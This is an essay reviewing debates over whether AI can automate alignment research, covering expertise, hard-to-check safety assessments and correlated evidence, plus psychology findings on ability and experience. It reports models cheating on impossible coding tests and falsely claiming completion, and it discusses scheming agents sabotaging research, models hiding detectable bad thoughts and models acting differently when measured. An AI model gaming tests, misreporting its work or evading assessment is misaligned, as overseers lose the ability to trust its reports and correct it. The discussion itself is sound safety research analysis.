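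It is harder to say whether faster research can replace a new generation of researchers. Copies of one model share the same intuitions, so their efforts might add up better than those of Soares's visionaries, but they might also all accept a bad concept and develop it quickly. Developers could train new models to get a fresh view, but those models would learn from much the same literature. *Why I don't believe Superalignment will work* compares alignment to digging through sand that may lie on bedrock. Human-level AI labor could clear the sand, but getting through bedrock would take a different kind of breakthrough. The essay's author thinks bedrock is more likely but cannot check before the digging is done.

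### The ignorant client

In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), Wentworth argues that the people who commission alignment research need expertise themselves. He begins with a comedy sketch in which a client orders seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some of them in green ink. The expert can't make the client see that the request is impossible. Wentworth argues that people who hand alignment to AI systems would be in the client's position, and that a better expert wouldn't fix this.

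Wentworth's example is a user who asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of its proposal. The model only predicts what text would usually follow such a question. Someone inspects its internal workings and correctly finds no attempt to deceive, so a manager concludes that the answer is trustworthy. They have missed that the model never evaluated the proposal's results. The example fits the trained research agents of 2026 less well than it fits a model that only predicts text, and Wentworth expected real mistakes to be subtler.

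An ignorant client also has trouble choosing an expert. Wentworth cites the programmer and essayist Paul Graham, who observed that a manager without taste cannot recognize a good designer. In AI training, the equivalent choice is which behavior to reward. If the people rating a model's alignment research cannot tell expert reasoning from a good imitation, training will reinforce both. Because the raters do not notice the failure, they cannot correct it on the next attempt. Better software could prevent some misunderstandings, but its designers would need to know which ones to expect.

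Wentworth advises people who hope to delegate alignment to learn more of it themselves, especially the parts about systems much smarter than humans. He doesn't expect anyone to master these soon, but thinks partial knowledge still helps. Habryka's rule in *There are only four skills* against delegating tasks you can't do yourself rests on a similar principle, that people who delegate work need to understand it. He and Wentworth differ mainly over how long that takes to learn.

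A review of Wentworth's essay replies that understanding an idea is easier than inventing it, so a client can benefit from work they could not have done. If this were mostly false, the reviewer argues, even someone who had solved alignment could not convince others, and open debate would not work in any field. The reviewer still sees two problems. Developers could train an AI system to explain its answers clearly, but people who don't understand alignment couldn't easily tell whether that training had carried over to alignment research. A reckless company might also ask its AI for a plan and carry it out too quickly.

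Commenters added that Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, could not design an iPhone alone and that people routinely buy work they could not do themselves. Wentworth answered that such purchases usually involve a standardized product, or a field whose experts can catch one another's mistakes. A defender of his argument described an uncle in the septic tank business who hired someone to write a customer-tracking app. The uncle could see that the app was slow and buggy, but he could not tell in advance which programmer would do better, and he could not afford to keep trying.

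An AI developer can make many more attempts than the uncle could. But the uncle knew his app was bad, whereas it is unclear whether people would notice a bad alignment plan. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth guesses that his whole disagreement with Christiano stems from different views about how easy it generally is to verify solutions.

### What do the experts know?

If alignment requires expertise, its experts must know something that a bright newcomer does not. But several people who think it requires expertise have a low opinion of the field's accumulated knowledge. For example, *Resources for Chapter 11*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, accompanies a chapter on current alignment work called "An Alchemy, Not a Science".

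Wentworth thinks experience in the field may even select for the wrong people. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, he imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when its sensors mislead people. She understands the problem well enough to see that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for policy work. Bob chooses an easier problem, produces small but visible results, and keeps his funding. If this happens often enough, most of the experienced researchers will be people like Bob.

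Wentworth also suggests a psychological explanation, which is that many researchers glimpse the hard problem, see no way to start, and turn back to an easier one. He mostly assumes that the field works on the wrong problems, though he apologizes to the researchers he criticizes and admits that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones. Even so, the story of Alice and Bob shows that a long career in alignment does not by itself prove relevant expertise.

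Wentworth would instead recruit physicists. He says that they tend to see ways into the hard problems immediately, and that nothing replaces years of technical study. The physicists Hanson describes gave up on other fields within an hour, whereas Wentworth says that physicists make progress where the field's own members do not. Both accounts rest on personal impressions, and neither man counted how many physicists fail. The publication records of scientists who change fields are better evidence. But if Wentworth is right, the necessary expertise is broad technical training rather than experience in alignment. Current AI models have been trained on a great deal of physics and mathematics, so his argument is less discouraging for automation than it first appears.

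Another problem is that, on Sotala's account, people become experts through feedback, and conceptual alignment research offers little of it. Twenty years of work without feedback could make researchers more confident but not much more skilled. The best answer is probably that counterexamples provide some feedback. When someone proposes a way to elicit latent knowledge, others try to describe a case in which it fails, and sometimes they succeed the same day. Researchers who have watched many proposals fail may learn which kinds are hopeless.

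Much of this knowledge is about what does not work. For example, Yudkowsky warns in his list for MIRI that training a model against a detector of bad thoughts will partly teach it to have bad thoughts that are harder to detect. A newcomer could easily miss this problem, which experimenters can test for in current models. But Yudkowsky has written the warning down, so an AI system can read it. To show that a system also needs years of practice, experts would have to demonstrate a skill that such lists do not convey.

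Yudkowsky counts as his peer anyone who could have written his list from scratch, without prompting. Nobody who has read the published list can take this test, and neither can a language model trained on it. He also says that some of his analysis is certainly mistaken, and that finding and fixing the errors takes the same ability. Correcting his analysis is therefore a more useful test, provided that someone other than Yudkowsky can confirm the errors.

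Hallquist would defer to experts when almost everyone with relevant experience agrees. Alignment researchers rarely agree that widely, and even the experts in this debate disagree about which problems matter. When eight members of Google DeepMind's alignment team assessed Yudkowsky's arguments in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, they recorded each person's agreement or disagreement separately, without issuing a joint verdict.

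A fairer test would use old proposals that seemed sound until someone found a fatal flaw. Experienced alignment researchers, physicists new to the field and AI systems trained before the flaw became public could all look for it. If the experienced researchers found no more flaws than the physicists, they would have learned little about judging proposals from their years in the field. Finding more would be evidence of expertise, though only in spotting the kinds of flaw that people eventually notice.

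## The case that checking the work is the main limit

In 2023 Leike told the 80,000 Hours podcast that evaluation is easier than generation for many tasks, including alignment research. If he was right, people could give the work to AI systems that know more than they do and keep the good results. The third position, that checking is the main limit, implies that this approach fails for some of the most important tasks.

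### How a safety assessment can fail without sabotage

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, make the most detailed case for this position. They picture a series of AI agents, each more capable than the last. Agent N and human researchers work on aligning the next one, Agent N+1. Their research produces an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming, or pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimate is high enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2. People do a smaller share of the research each time.

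The assessment has to be calibrated as well as reassuring. When assessors say they are 99% sure that a model is safe, they should be right about 99 times in 100.

This plan fails if the first agent is already scheming and sabotages the research. It also fails if nobody finds a way to align the next agent, though people would at least know they had failed. Bowkis and colleagues set both possibilities aside. They worry that research nobody has sabotaged could look convincing but contain errors people don't notice, leading them to deploy a dangerous model.

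Such errors are unlikely to last in a checkable task, one that people can score quickly and reliably, such as proving a theorem. A hard-to-check task is one that people can assess only by fallible judgment. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with tasks on which this judgment is systematically wrong. (Nobody can write down exactly what makes a picture show a bus, but people are very good at recognizing one.)

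They say a safety assessment depends on two tasks of this kind. One is deciding what researchers can conclude about alignment from a measurement. Researchers can't safely put a powerful model in a position to do serious harm and watch what happens, so they use substitutes such as honesty tests, probes of the model's internal activity and experiments on weaker models. Someone then has to judge how strongly a good result on a substitute indicates that the powerful model would behave safely in that position. The other task is combining many pieces of evidence whose errors may be related.

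Scientists in other fields also misjudge evidence. In the 19th century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light. They gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905. Physicists could correct the mistake because they could keep testing. Bowkis and colleagues, like Yudkowsky, argue that alignment researchers cannot rely on correcting mistakes this way, because people might discover that an assessment was too optimistic only by deploying a misaligned model.

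*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for the institute's alignment team, compares alignment with training an AI system to make money. A developer could have the system trade with virtual money, then with real money, and finally let it try to raise the value of a whole company. Each test is more realistic and riskier than the last, but a reckless company could survive several failures even at the final stage. Alignment may have no such range of tests. The note leaves open how much we can learn about superhuman models from experiments on current ones, and whether models will keep improving gradually. If progress is gradual, each failure is more likely to be a useful warning about the next model.

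### Why AI research may be harder to check

People make mistakes in research too, so Bowkis and colleagues need reasons to expect worse from AI systems. They give four main ones.

The case starts with optimization pressure. Developers train AI agents partly on human approval, which teaches the agents to avoid the mistakes that reviewers catch but not the ones they miss. Suppose an agent tends to make 100 errors, and reviewers would catch 80. If training removes exactly those 80, the next reviewer will find nothing wrong even though 20 errors remain.

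AI agents may make mistakes that people would not. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. This is easy to fix once someone notices it, but reviewers mostly know to look for human mistakes. A solution for aligning superintelligent systems might also depend on concepts or arguments that no human can follow, in which case reviewers could not find the errors. Agents that share weights, training data and training methods are also likely to make the same mistakes.

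The paper's introduction gives volume as a fifth reason. Agents that produce more research also produce more errors, and reviewers have less time for each result. The problem gets worse if agents start designing the metrics too. A benchmark that rewards a model for never changing its answer, like the one in the sycophancy example, would then mislead every agent that optimized for it.

Of these reasons, optimization pressure is probably the most convincing, because it requires only that developers train on the judgments of imperfect reviewers. The evidence from current models is more mixed. Bowkis and colleagues report that on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of attempts. So models do pass off failures as successes, at least on impossible tasks, but testers caught them. Bowkis and colleagues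 agree that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, so the claim that they will become much harder to catch remains a prediction.

### Ten studies with one flaw

Combining evidence is the less familiar of the two tasks, and it can go badly wrong when papers share a flaw. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next agent is not scheming, but all assume the same theory of how models behave. Suppose the agent is in fact scheming, and each paper has a 20% chance of wrongly clearing it. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten papers clear it is 0.2¹⁰, about one in ten million. If one shared flaw causes every error, the papers are all wrong together, so the chance is 20%.

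The sharing does not have to be complete. In each row of this table, every study still has a 20% error rate.

| Where the errors come from | Chance that all ten studies wrongly clear the agent |
|---|---|
| independent errors only | 0.00001% |
| a shared flaw that misleads all ten 1% of the time, plus independent errors | 1% |
| a shared flaw that misleads all ten 10% of the time, plus independent errors | 10% |
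| one shared flaw only | 20% |

Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent is scheming, and each study reaches the correct verdict 80% of the time, whether or not the agent is scheming. After ten favorable results, the developer should put the risk at about one in a million if the studies are independent, but at one in five if they share all their errors. In the second case, a developer who assumed independence would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 200,000, even if every paper's stated error rate were correct.

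Another ninety studies with the same flaw would not reduce the 20% chance of a unanimous wrong answer, but one study with the same error rate and an unrelated method would cut it to 4%. A developer with plenty of AI labor should therefore try different methods before running more studies, but it also has to know which methods are really different. Shared assumptions are harder to spot than shared techniques because nobody may have stated them. The links between studies' errors can also change suddenly. If many studies assume that a model cannot manipulate its own training, they all fail once a model learns how. Basing the assessment on a few key papers simplifies the arithmetic, but the assessment then depends on the judgment of whoever picked them.

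A commenter on the paper by Bowkis and colleagues pointed to the models that financial firms used to price bundles of loans before the 2008 crisis. Analysts had estimated the correlations in these models from a period in which house prices had only risen. The commenter doubts that a better way of combining the evidence would have caught the mistake, because the mistake was in the choice of evidence. People share errors too, as these analysts and the physicists who believed in the aether did. AI systems would probably share more of their errors than people do, but nobody knows how many more.

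### Would anyone be fooled?

Another commenter thinks the paper exaggerates the risk of false confidence. Readers will know that some AI research is bad without knowing which parts, so they will discount all of it. Millions of AI-written papers might then change people's minds only as much as thousands of human-written ones. The main harm would be lost productivity. Checking would still be the main limit, since developers would have far more research than they could trust. The danger of a misleading assessment would be smaller, but people who were already too optimistic would have little reason to change their minds.

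Another commenter, who works on verifying "physical AI", argued that part of the problem is ordinary engineering. Testers can list the situations that matter, measure how many they have covered, and keep searching for kinds they left out. These methods do not show whether a test is relevant to alignment or help with correlated evidence. The commenter thinks the part that is truly hard to check is narrower than the paper suggests, and lies mostly where a system behaves differently because someone is measuring it.

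Bowkis and colleagues consider two ways to train agents for hard-to-check tasks. Developers could train them on similar tasks that are easier to check and rely on the skill carrying over. But measuring whether it has carried over requires scoring the hard task, which people cannot do. Or developers could use scalable oversight, in which AI systems extend what people can evaluate. In debate, for instance, two AI systems argue about a result until a human judge has to decide only one disputed step. Some of those steps will still need difficult judgment, and current methods have no good way to combine the answers when their errors are correlated.

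### Vague questions and weak institutions

Africa places the main limit earlier, before there is any result to check. In March 2026, Africa expected AI to automate nearly all well-specified technical work, such as running a known test on a new model, within 6 to 12 months. Turning a vague concern into a precise question would take longer to automate, for example defining "deceptive alignment" exactly enough to write a test for it and be confident that it tests the right thing. An AI system can suggest 20 definitions, but in Africa's view people still have to judge which one captures the concern. Africa expected AI to make this work perhaps twice as productive, with no sudden change within 18 months.

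Africa's evidence is that three of the five research agendas under review explicitly had not found the right precise questions. That shows where researchers were stuck but is weak evidence about what AI systems can do, and Africa calls the quantitative evidence "thin". Africa also guessed that AI would automate well-defined mathematical work 6 to 12 months later than machine learning experiments. The proofs of autumn 2026 make that guess look too cautious, though people had supplied the exact statements to prove. Africa says the forecast could change if researchers build tools that quickly derive testable predictions from a definition, or if taste turns out to be a product of reasoning and search.

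*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, argues that structural barriers hold alignment research back more than a lack of intelligence does, and that useful progress depends on building institutional capacity. It disputes the "big" version of the case for automation, which assumes that alignment research is limited by AI capability and will therefore speed up as the risks grow. Some researchers and forecasters have concluded from this assumption that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months.

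Shared errors give some support to this view. Copies of a model share its errors, so a developer cannot get an independent opinion by running more of them. It might need a second organization that uses different models, has access to the developer's data and can delay a release. Setting that up could easily take longer than 6 to 12 months, so it would be a mistake to wait until the critical period to start. The second organization would also need good judgment, and even a well-funded one would add little if it shared the developer's assumptions.

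### The reply from ordinary science

Carlsmith is more optimistic because he thinks much alignment research resembles ordinary science. He sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" work, they ask whether a score improved. In "normal science", such as biology or physics, they also ask whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean. These questions are less precise, but the progress and wide agreement in those sciences show that people have answered them fairly well. Carlsmith credits this success to repeated experimental testing and formal methods such as mathematics.

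Much alignment research has the first of these advantages. One of Carlsmith's examples is the discovery that language models trained to write insecure code become misaligned in other ways. Other researchers can repeat the experiment, propose explanations and test them. They can also run experiments at computer speed, and they can inspect and alter a model's internals much more freely than neuroscientists can inspect and alter a brain. Companies have a commercial reason to work on the same evaluation problems, because they want to automate biology and other sciences.

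Carlsmith agrees that people are much worse at judging conceptual research, where they can only think and argue. He hopes automated empirical research will help them improve. For example, developers could test whether a model helps physicists from other specialties reach recent string theory results that the model has not seen. They could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether AI assistance helps people find them. They could also train a model on easy problems and test it on harder ones that people can still check, to help estimate how well it would do on problems that people can't check.

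People can also evaluate the process behind a piece of work. A reader who cannot follow a string theory textbook may still trust it because of its authors' reputations and peer review. Similarly, good evidence that an AI system is honestly trying to help could partly make up for being unable to check its arguments, though it would not rule out honest mistakes.

People could run these experiments, which makes the reply stronger than a general appeal to progress. But the experiments only show which methods work when somebody already knows the answer. Applying the lesson to alignment questions that nobody can answer still requires judging how similar the cases are. Carlsmith also accepts that a failed safety case could do far more harm than a failed attempt to improve a model, which developers can usually retry.

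The two sides partly agree about the safety assessment itself. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build an alignment MVP without major conceptual advances that they cannot test. But he calls the safety case for it partly a conceptual project, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into one accurate estimate of risk. He notes that this is also true in nuclear energy and aerospace. Those industries, however, have been able to learn from accidents. Bowkis and colleagues would say that an undetected error in combining the evidence could be fatal.

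So far, automation seems to be following the order Carlsmith expected. Leike, now at Anthropic, writes in *Alignment is not solved* that during 2025 Claude took over almost all research coding and most transcript reading. He adds that tasks such as applying research taste might become the bottleneck. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) similarly warns that success on measurable problems may not extend to research that is hard to supervise.

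### Is conceptual work different in kind?

One critic objected that Carlsmith had underestimated how much ordinary science depends on conceptual thinking. The critic had found two figures for how long neurotransmitters take to be reabsorbed after release, about 1 millisecond and about 10 milliseconds. In the critic's example, an imaginary scientist called "Emma the Empirical Fundamentalist" repeats both experiments, gets the same two numbers, and decides that biology is messy and that results depend on the method. She doesn't notice that one of the experiments did not measure what the experimenters thought it did. The critic expects some alignment experiments to have the same fault.

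Carlsmith replied that research can depend on conceptual thinking without being "conceptual" in his sense. Einstein's relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it does not count as "conceptual" research because people could test it. If an AI system suggested that one of the neurotransmitter studies had measured the wrong thing, scientists could probably design an experiment to check.

The critic then made a better objection, which is that researchers can't easily check whether an AI system has overlooked something. If researchers ask a system whether a paper is missing any key idea, they can usually check an idea it names, but they have no comparable way to check an answer that nothing is missing. Training can therefore reward a system for the insights it offers without showing how many it has overlooked. A safety assessment needs both kinds of answer, because it has to establish that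 nobody has missed an important way for the model to be dangerous.

Carlsmith answered that this problem is not special to alignment. A developer who asks a system for ways to make training more efficient also can't tell how many good ideas it failed to mention. The critic roughly agreed, and both expect companies to work on the problem because companies need better conceptual thinking for ordinary science too. But a missed idea can do more harm in alignment, because a developer who overlooks a way for a model to deceive its testers may deploy that model, whereas overlooking a more efficient design only costs some money.

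Another commenter thought Carlsmith should drop his three categories and discuss only how easy progress is to verify. The commenter argued that in ordinary science, a few people with good judgment often see the answer early, then collect evidence until the others have to accept it. In the commenter's view, philosophers have no such evidence, so bad ideas survive and the people who hold them can hire others like themselves. Carlsmith accepted that ease of verification is what ultimately matters, but wanted to keep the explanation of what makes verification easy. Conceptual work therefore looks harder to verify than ordinary science, but the difference is one of degree. Some of it will become testable as models improve, as several older ideas about deception already have, though perhaps not before a developer has to rely on it.

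### Expertise in the checker

All this could be read as the second position applied to the person who checks the work. Wentworth's argument about the ignorant client supports this reading, as does Africa's expectation that senior researchers with good taste will become much more valuable as experiments get cheaper. Bowkis and colleagues themselves propose experiments with tasks that only experts can check, and for those tasks the solution is to find an expert.

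However, they propose them only as substitutes for tasks that experts also judge badly. The physicists who believed in the aether were experts in physics. Ten expert reviewers who share an assumption are much like ten studies with the same flaw, and a less experienced reviewer from another field might help more than an eleventh expert. Human experts can also keep up with models only to a point. FAR.AI, an AI safety organization, reports in *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) that models have already overtaken the expert graders of some benchmarks.

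Bowkis and colleagues suggest a red-team exercise that could help distinguish the two explanations. One team gets an AI agent to hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team tries to find them with AI assistance. If experienced alignment researchers found many more errors than able newcomers did, a shortage of expertise would be largely what limits checking. If both groups missed the same errors, hiring more experts would not be enough.

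The lack of feedback, already a difficulty for the second position, is most severe here because nobody can safely find out whether an assessment of a very powerful model was right. Even if a sufficiently able AI system could do better than human experts by reasoning alone, as the first position would predict, people would still need some reason to believe its assessment. A system that was persuasive but wrong could give them the same reason.

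## Intelligence, practice and knowledge in human expert performance

For about a century, psychologists have measured how well ability, practice and knowledge predict what people achieve. Their results give some support to both Habryka, who thinks intelligence matters more than experience, and people who think expertise must be acquired.

### Ability and experience at work

*The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) summarizes 85 years of research on predicting which job applicants will do well. It gives the best-known estimate of the correlation between general ability and job performance, 0.51. Years of experience in the same or a similar job correlated only 0.18 with performance. The 0.51 is for jobs of medium complexity and comes from a US government database of more than 32,000 employees in 515 jobs. The correlation was 0.58 for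 professional and managerial jobs and 0.23 for completely unskilled ones.

John Hunter estimated the correlation of 0.51 by correcting an observed correlation of 0.28 between test scores and supervisors' ratings in medium-complexity jobs. Supervisors rate inconsistently, which makes the observed correlation lower than the true one. Hunter assumed that two supervisors' ratings of the same worker correlate about 0.6, and dividing 0.28 by the square root of 0.6 gives 0.36. Employees also vary less in ability than applicants do, because employers have already turned some applicants away, and this narrower range lowers the correlation further. Hunter's correction for this raised the estimate by another 42%, to 0.51.

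Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, reject the second correction. The employers in these studies had not used the test scores to hire anyone, so hiring could have narrowed the range of ability only indirectly. Hiring the top half of applicants by test score reduces the spread of scores by 40%, but hiring the top half by an interview that correlates 0.5 with the test reduces it by less than 10%. Hunter's correction would be right only if employers had hired by a method that correlated at least 0.8 with the test, and Sackett and colleagues found no common method above about 0.5. They dropped the correction, included jobs at every level and added newer and European studies, which lowered the estimate to 0.31. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023), a meta-analysis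 that uses only studies from this century, gives an estimate of 0.22 from 153 samples with 40,740 workers.

Critics say that the revision corrects too little and ignores job complexity. In their reply, *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis*, Sackett's team supports the correction wherever researchers have the information it needs, and argues that omitting it usually lowers the estimate only modestly. The point about complexity matters more here, because research is complex work. If Hunter raised the figure for professional and managerial jobs by the same 42%, removing that correction leaves about 0.41, which is probably a better guide to research than an average over all jobs.

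Experience predicted performance even less well in newer work. Van Iddekinge, Arnold and colleagues (2019), in *A meta-analysis of the criterion-related validity of prehire work experience*, combined 44 samples totaling 11,785 workers and found a correlation of 0.06 between experience before hiring and performance in the new job. The correlation was still just 0.07 when they counted only experience with relevant tasks, jobs or occupations.

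The table's bracketed figures are squared correlations, which give the share of the variance in performance associated with the predictor. The last column comes from Sackett and colleagues, except for the figure on experience, which comes from Van Iddekinge and colleagues.

| Predictor of job performance | Schmidt and Hunter | Newer estimate |
|---|---|---|
| test of general ability | 0.51 (26%) | 0.31 (10%) |
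| test of job knowledge | 0.48 (23%) | 0.40 (16%) |
| sample of the work itself | 0.54 (29%) | 0.33 (11%) |
| previous experience | 0.18 (3%) | 0.06 (0.4%) |

In the newer estimates, job knowledge predicts workers' performance better than general ability does, while time spent in similar jobs predicts almost nothing. Years of experience are therefore a poor measure of expertise. Employers may also weaken the correlation between experience and performance, since they are likely to hire inexperienced applicants only if something else about them is impressive.

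Differences in ability can noticeably affect output even when they explain only 10% of the variance in performance. With a correlation of 0.31, people one standard deviation above average in ability (about the 84th percentile) perform 0.31 standard deviations above average. Schmidt and Hunter report that in professional and managerial jobs, one standard deviation of output equals 48% of the average worker's output. These people would therefore produce about 15% more than the average worker, or 24% more if the correlation were 0.51.

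Experience also matters more at the start. In medium-complexity jobs, performance rose steadily for about five years and then leveled off. Among workers with five years or less in the job, experience correlated 0.33 with supervisors' ratings and 0.47 with performance on samples of the work. This fits Habryka's impression that people with four years of experience perform about as well as people with twenty. But five years is ten times the six months he allows for learning a new skill, although most employees do not spend all their working hours trying to improve.

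### How ability turns into performance

Schmidt and Hunter argue that able people do better mainly because they learn the job faster and learn more of it. Their evidence comes from path analysis, in which researchers assume which factors cause which others, then use correlations to estimate the strength of each link. *Impact of Job Experience and Ability on Job Knowledge, Work Sample Performance* (Schmidt, Hunter and Outerbridge, 1986) applied this method to four studies with 1,474 people in total.

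Schmidt and Hunter report that ability improves job performance mainly by increasing job knowledge. Suppose that one standard deviation of ability raises knowledge by 0.5 standard deviations, and that each standard deviation of knowledge raises performance by 0.6. The indirect effect of ability, through knowledge, is then 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3. Ability may also have a direct effect, for example when a worker solves a problem that the training did not cover. In nonsupervisory jobs, the reported direct effect is only about 20% as large as the indirect one. In the example it would be 0.06, so about five-sixths of the benefit of ability would come through knowledge. In supervisory jobs, the direct effect is about half as large as the indirect one, so about two-thirds of the benefit comes through knowledge. Experience also improves performance mainly through knowledge, with a direct effect about 30%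 as large as the indirect one.

In a smaller study, *The Impact of Job Knowledge in the Cognitive Ability-Performance Relationship*, 200 undergraduates took an ability test and a job knowledge test and then ran a simulated truck dispatching office. Job knowledge predicted their performance better than ability did, and ability again affected performance through knowledge.

These results favor one of the milder meanings of "replace". Able workers learned the job quickly, but they still relied on job knowledge. However, path analysis cannot test its causal assumptions, and a job knowledge test partly measures ability, since able people usually score higher on it. The larger direct effect in supervisory jobs suggests that reasoning matters more when work is less routine. If so, the direct effect could be even larger in research, which these studies did not cover.

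In *Domain-General Models of Expertise*, Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald (2019) examined whether ability still matters once people have learned a job. They used data on 10,088 members of the US military in 31 jobs, who had taken an ability test and later performed job tasks in front of assessors. The two scores correlated 0.34 among people in their first year, 0.21 in the second year, 0.19 in the third, and 0.22 among those who had served longer. Ability therefore mattered less after the first year, but its importance did not keep declining.

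An earlier analysis of the same project grouped people by test score. Even with more than three years of service, the lowest group (10th to 30th percentiles) performed worse than the highest group (65th percentile and above) did in its first year.

These data also bear on whether the effects of ability and knowledge on performance add or multiply. If they multiplied, the performance gap between high and low scorers should widen with experience. Hambrick and colleagues found that it narrowed, but this effect explained only 0.05% of the variance in performance. The effects of ability and experience were therefore roughly additive, at least in jobs such as cook and tank crew member, and with time served as a proxy for knowledge.

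The same review describes a study of geologists that suggests the opposite. Its 67 participants, who ranged widely in knowledge and experience, each had to infer an area's bedrock structure from the visible rocks and map it. Spatial ability made the maps more accurate only among people who knew less geology. Perhaps someone who recognizes a rock formation has less need to reason about its shape. This task is closer to research than most in the literature, but the sample was small. Of 15 studies that compared people at different skill levels, Hambrick and colleagues count three in which expertise reduced the effect of ability, ten in which it did not, and two with unclear results. They draw no strong conclusion because most of the studies were too small.

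### Chess, football and the violin

Studies of games and music usually make knowledge and practice look more important. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess positions to a master, a strong amateur and a beginner for five seconds each and asked them to rebuild the positions from memory. The master placed far more pieces correctly than the others when the positions came from real games, but had no advantage when the pieces were arranged at random. Chase and Simon concluded that masters recognize familiar groups of pieces, which they called chunks, rather than having unusually good memories. These chunks are an example of the mental representations in Sotala's account of expertise, and they are of little use outside chess.

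Wolfgang Schneider, Joachim Körkel and Franz Weinert tested in 1989 whether knowledge could outweigh general aptitude. They gave schoolchildren a story about football. Children who knew a lot about the game remembered and understood the story better, and among children with similar knowledge, aptitude made hardly any difference. Low-aptitude children who knew football did better than high-aptitude children who did not. But the high-aptitude novices had no chance to study the game first, so the experiment did not measure how quickly they would have caught up, which is what Habryka's claim is about.

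In 1993 Anders Ericsson and two colleagues argued that differences in skill come mostly from deliberate practice, meaning structured activity people do specifically to improve. They found that the best violin students at a music academy in Berlin had practiced alone for many more hours than weaker students. *Deliberate practice and performance in music, games, sports, education, and professions* (Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald, 2014) tested the idea more widely by combining 157 results covering more than 11,000 people.

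| Field | Variance that deliberate practice explained | Equivalent correlation |
|---|---|---|
| games | 26% | 0.51 |
| music | 21% | 0.46 |
| sports | 18% | 0.42 |
| education | 4% | 0.20 |
| professions | less than 1% | less than 0.10 |

Practice explained about 12% of the variance in performance across all fields, according to Princeton University's *Becoming an expert takes more than practice* (2014), in which Brooke Macnamara calls practice "unquestionably important" but much less so than its advocates had claimed. Macnamara (2016) points out in *The relationship between deliberate practice and performance in sports* that part of the remaining variance is probably measurement error, because people imperfectly remember how much they practiced over many years. A reanalysis that allowed for unreliable measurement raised the share to about a third in chess and music. That still leaves large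 differences between people. Fernand Gobet and Guillermo Campitelli found that some chess masters had done about 3,000 hours of deliberate practice and others more than 23,000.

Researchers may still learn from doing research, despite the tiny share for professions. A violinist's practice is separate from performing and easy to count in hours, whereas professionals learn mostly by working. They also get worse feedback than chess players. So the table probably reflects the difficulty of practicing a profession more than how much professionals need to know.

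Hambrick and colleagues report a meta-analysis by Burgoyne and others of 19 studies of intelligence and chess skill. On average, measures of cognitive ability correlated 0.22 with chess skill, which is about 5% of the variance. After a correction to the published figures, the correlation for fluid intelligence was 0.33 among unranked players and 0.10 among ranked ones. This difference may not mean that intelligence stops mattering once people become good, because nearly all the unranked players were children and nearly all the ranked ones were adults. The studies also measured skill differently, using chess tests for unranked players and tournament ratings for ranked ones. Ranked players may also be more similar in ability, since weaker players tend to give up, which would lower the correlation.

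Nemanja Vaci and colleagues (2019) followed tournament chess players through their careers rather than comparing them at one moment, so the study could show how their skill developed. The more intelligent players gained more from the same amount of practice. They improved faster, reached a higher peak and declined less in old age. The effects of ability and practice therefore seem to multiply to some extent in chess, whereas the effects of ability and experience only added in the military data. One possible reason is that chess has no obvious ceiling, while a good cook or supply clerk eventually learns most of what the job requires.

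When researchers measure both general ability and domain-specific practice or knowledge in the same group, the domain-specific factor usually explains more of the variance in performance. In a study of 57 pianists, deliberate practice explained 45% of the variance in sight-reading, and working memory explained another 7%. Among 155 students with varying experience of poker, knowledge of the game explained about 36% of the variance in several poker skills, and working memory again added about 7%. These results are good evidence that ability does not replace expertise. They are weaker evidence about which matters more, because a poker knowledge test resembles poker much more closely than a memory test does, and ability may have helped some students learn more about poker.

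### The top of the range

*Can aptitude tests really predict your performance?* (Medical Xpress, 2011) describes a study in which higher scores kept predicting better performance even at the top of the scale. This is evidence against the idea that ability stops helping above some threshold, a version of which Malcolm Gladwell popularized in *Outliers* (2008). If that idea were true, making an already very able researcher more able would achieve little.

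Researchers in the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth gave the SAT, a US college admissions test, to gifted children by the age of 13 and followed more than 2,300 who scored in the top 1%. Hambrick and colleagues report that those at the 99.9th percentile were about five times as likely as those at the 99.1st to have published in a science or engineering journal as adults, and about three times as likely to have a patent. These percentiles correspond to IQ scores of about 146 and 135, so a gap of only 11 points among exceptionally able people went with large differences in achievement.

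Better research does not explain all of the fivefold difference. Children with higher scores may also have been more likely to choose science, enter the best universities and get positions that allow research. *General mental ability in the world of work* (2004), a review of the evidence on careers, finds that ability predicts both the level of occupation people reach and how well they perform in it. Publishing at all is also a low bar compared with being among the best in a field.

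The correlations are much weaker among scientists and people training to be scientists. Hambrick and colleagues cite a study of 6,300 people with doctorates in which ability in high school correlated only 0.04 to 0.10 with how often others later cited their work. The Graduate Record Examination (GRE), a US admissions test for graduate school, has a general test and separate subject tests, so a large meta-analysis of the exam can compare ability and knowledge directly. These are its estimates after statistical corrections.

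| Outcome | General test | Subject test |
|---|---|---|
| citations | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| amount of research produced | 0.10 | 0.21 |

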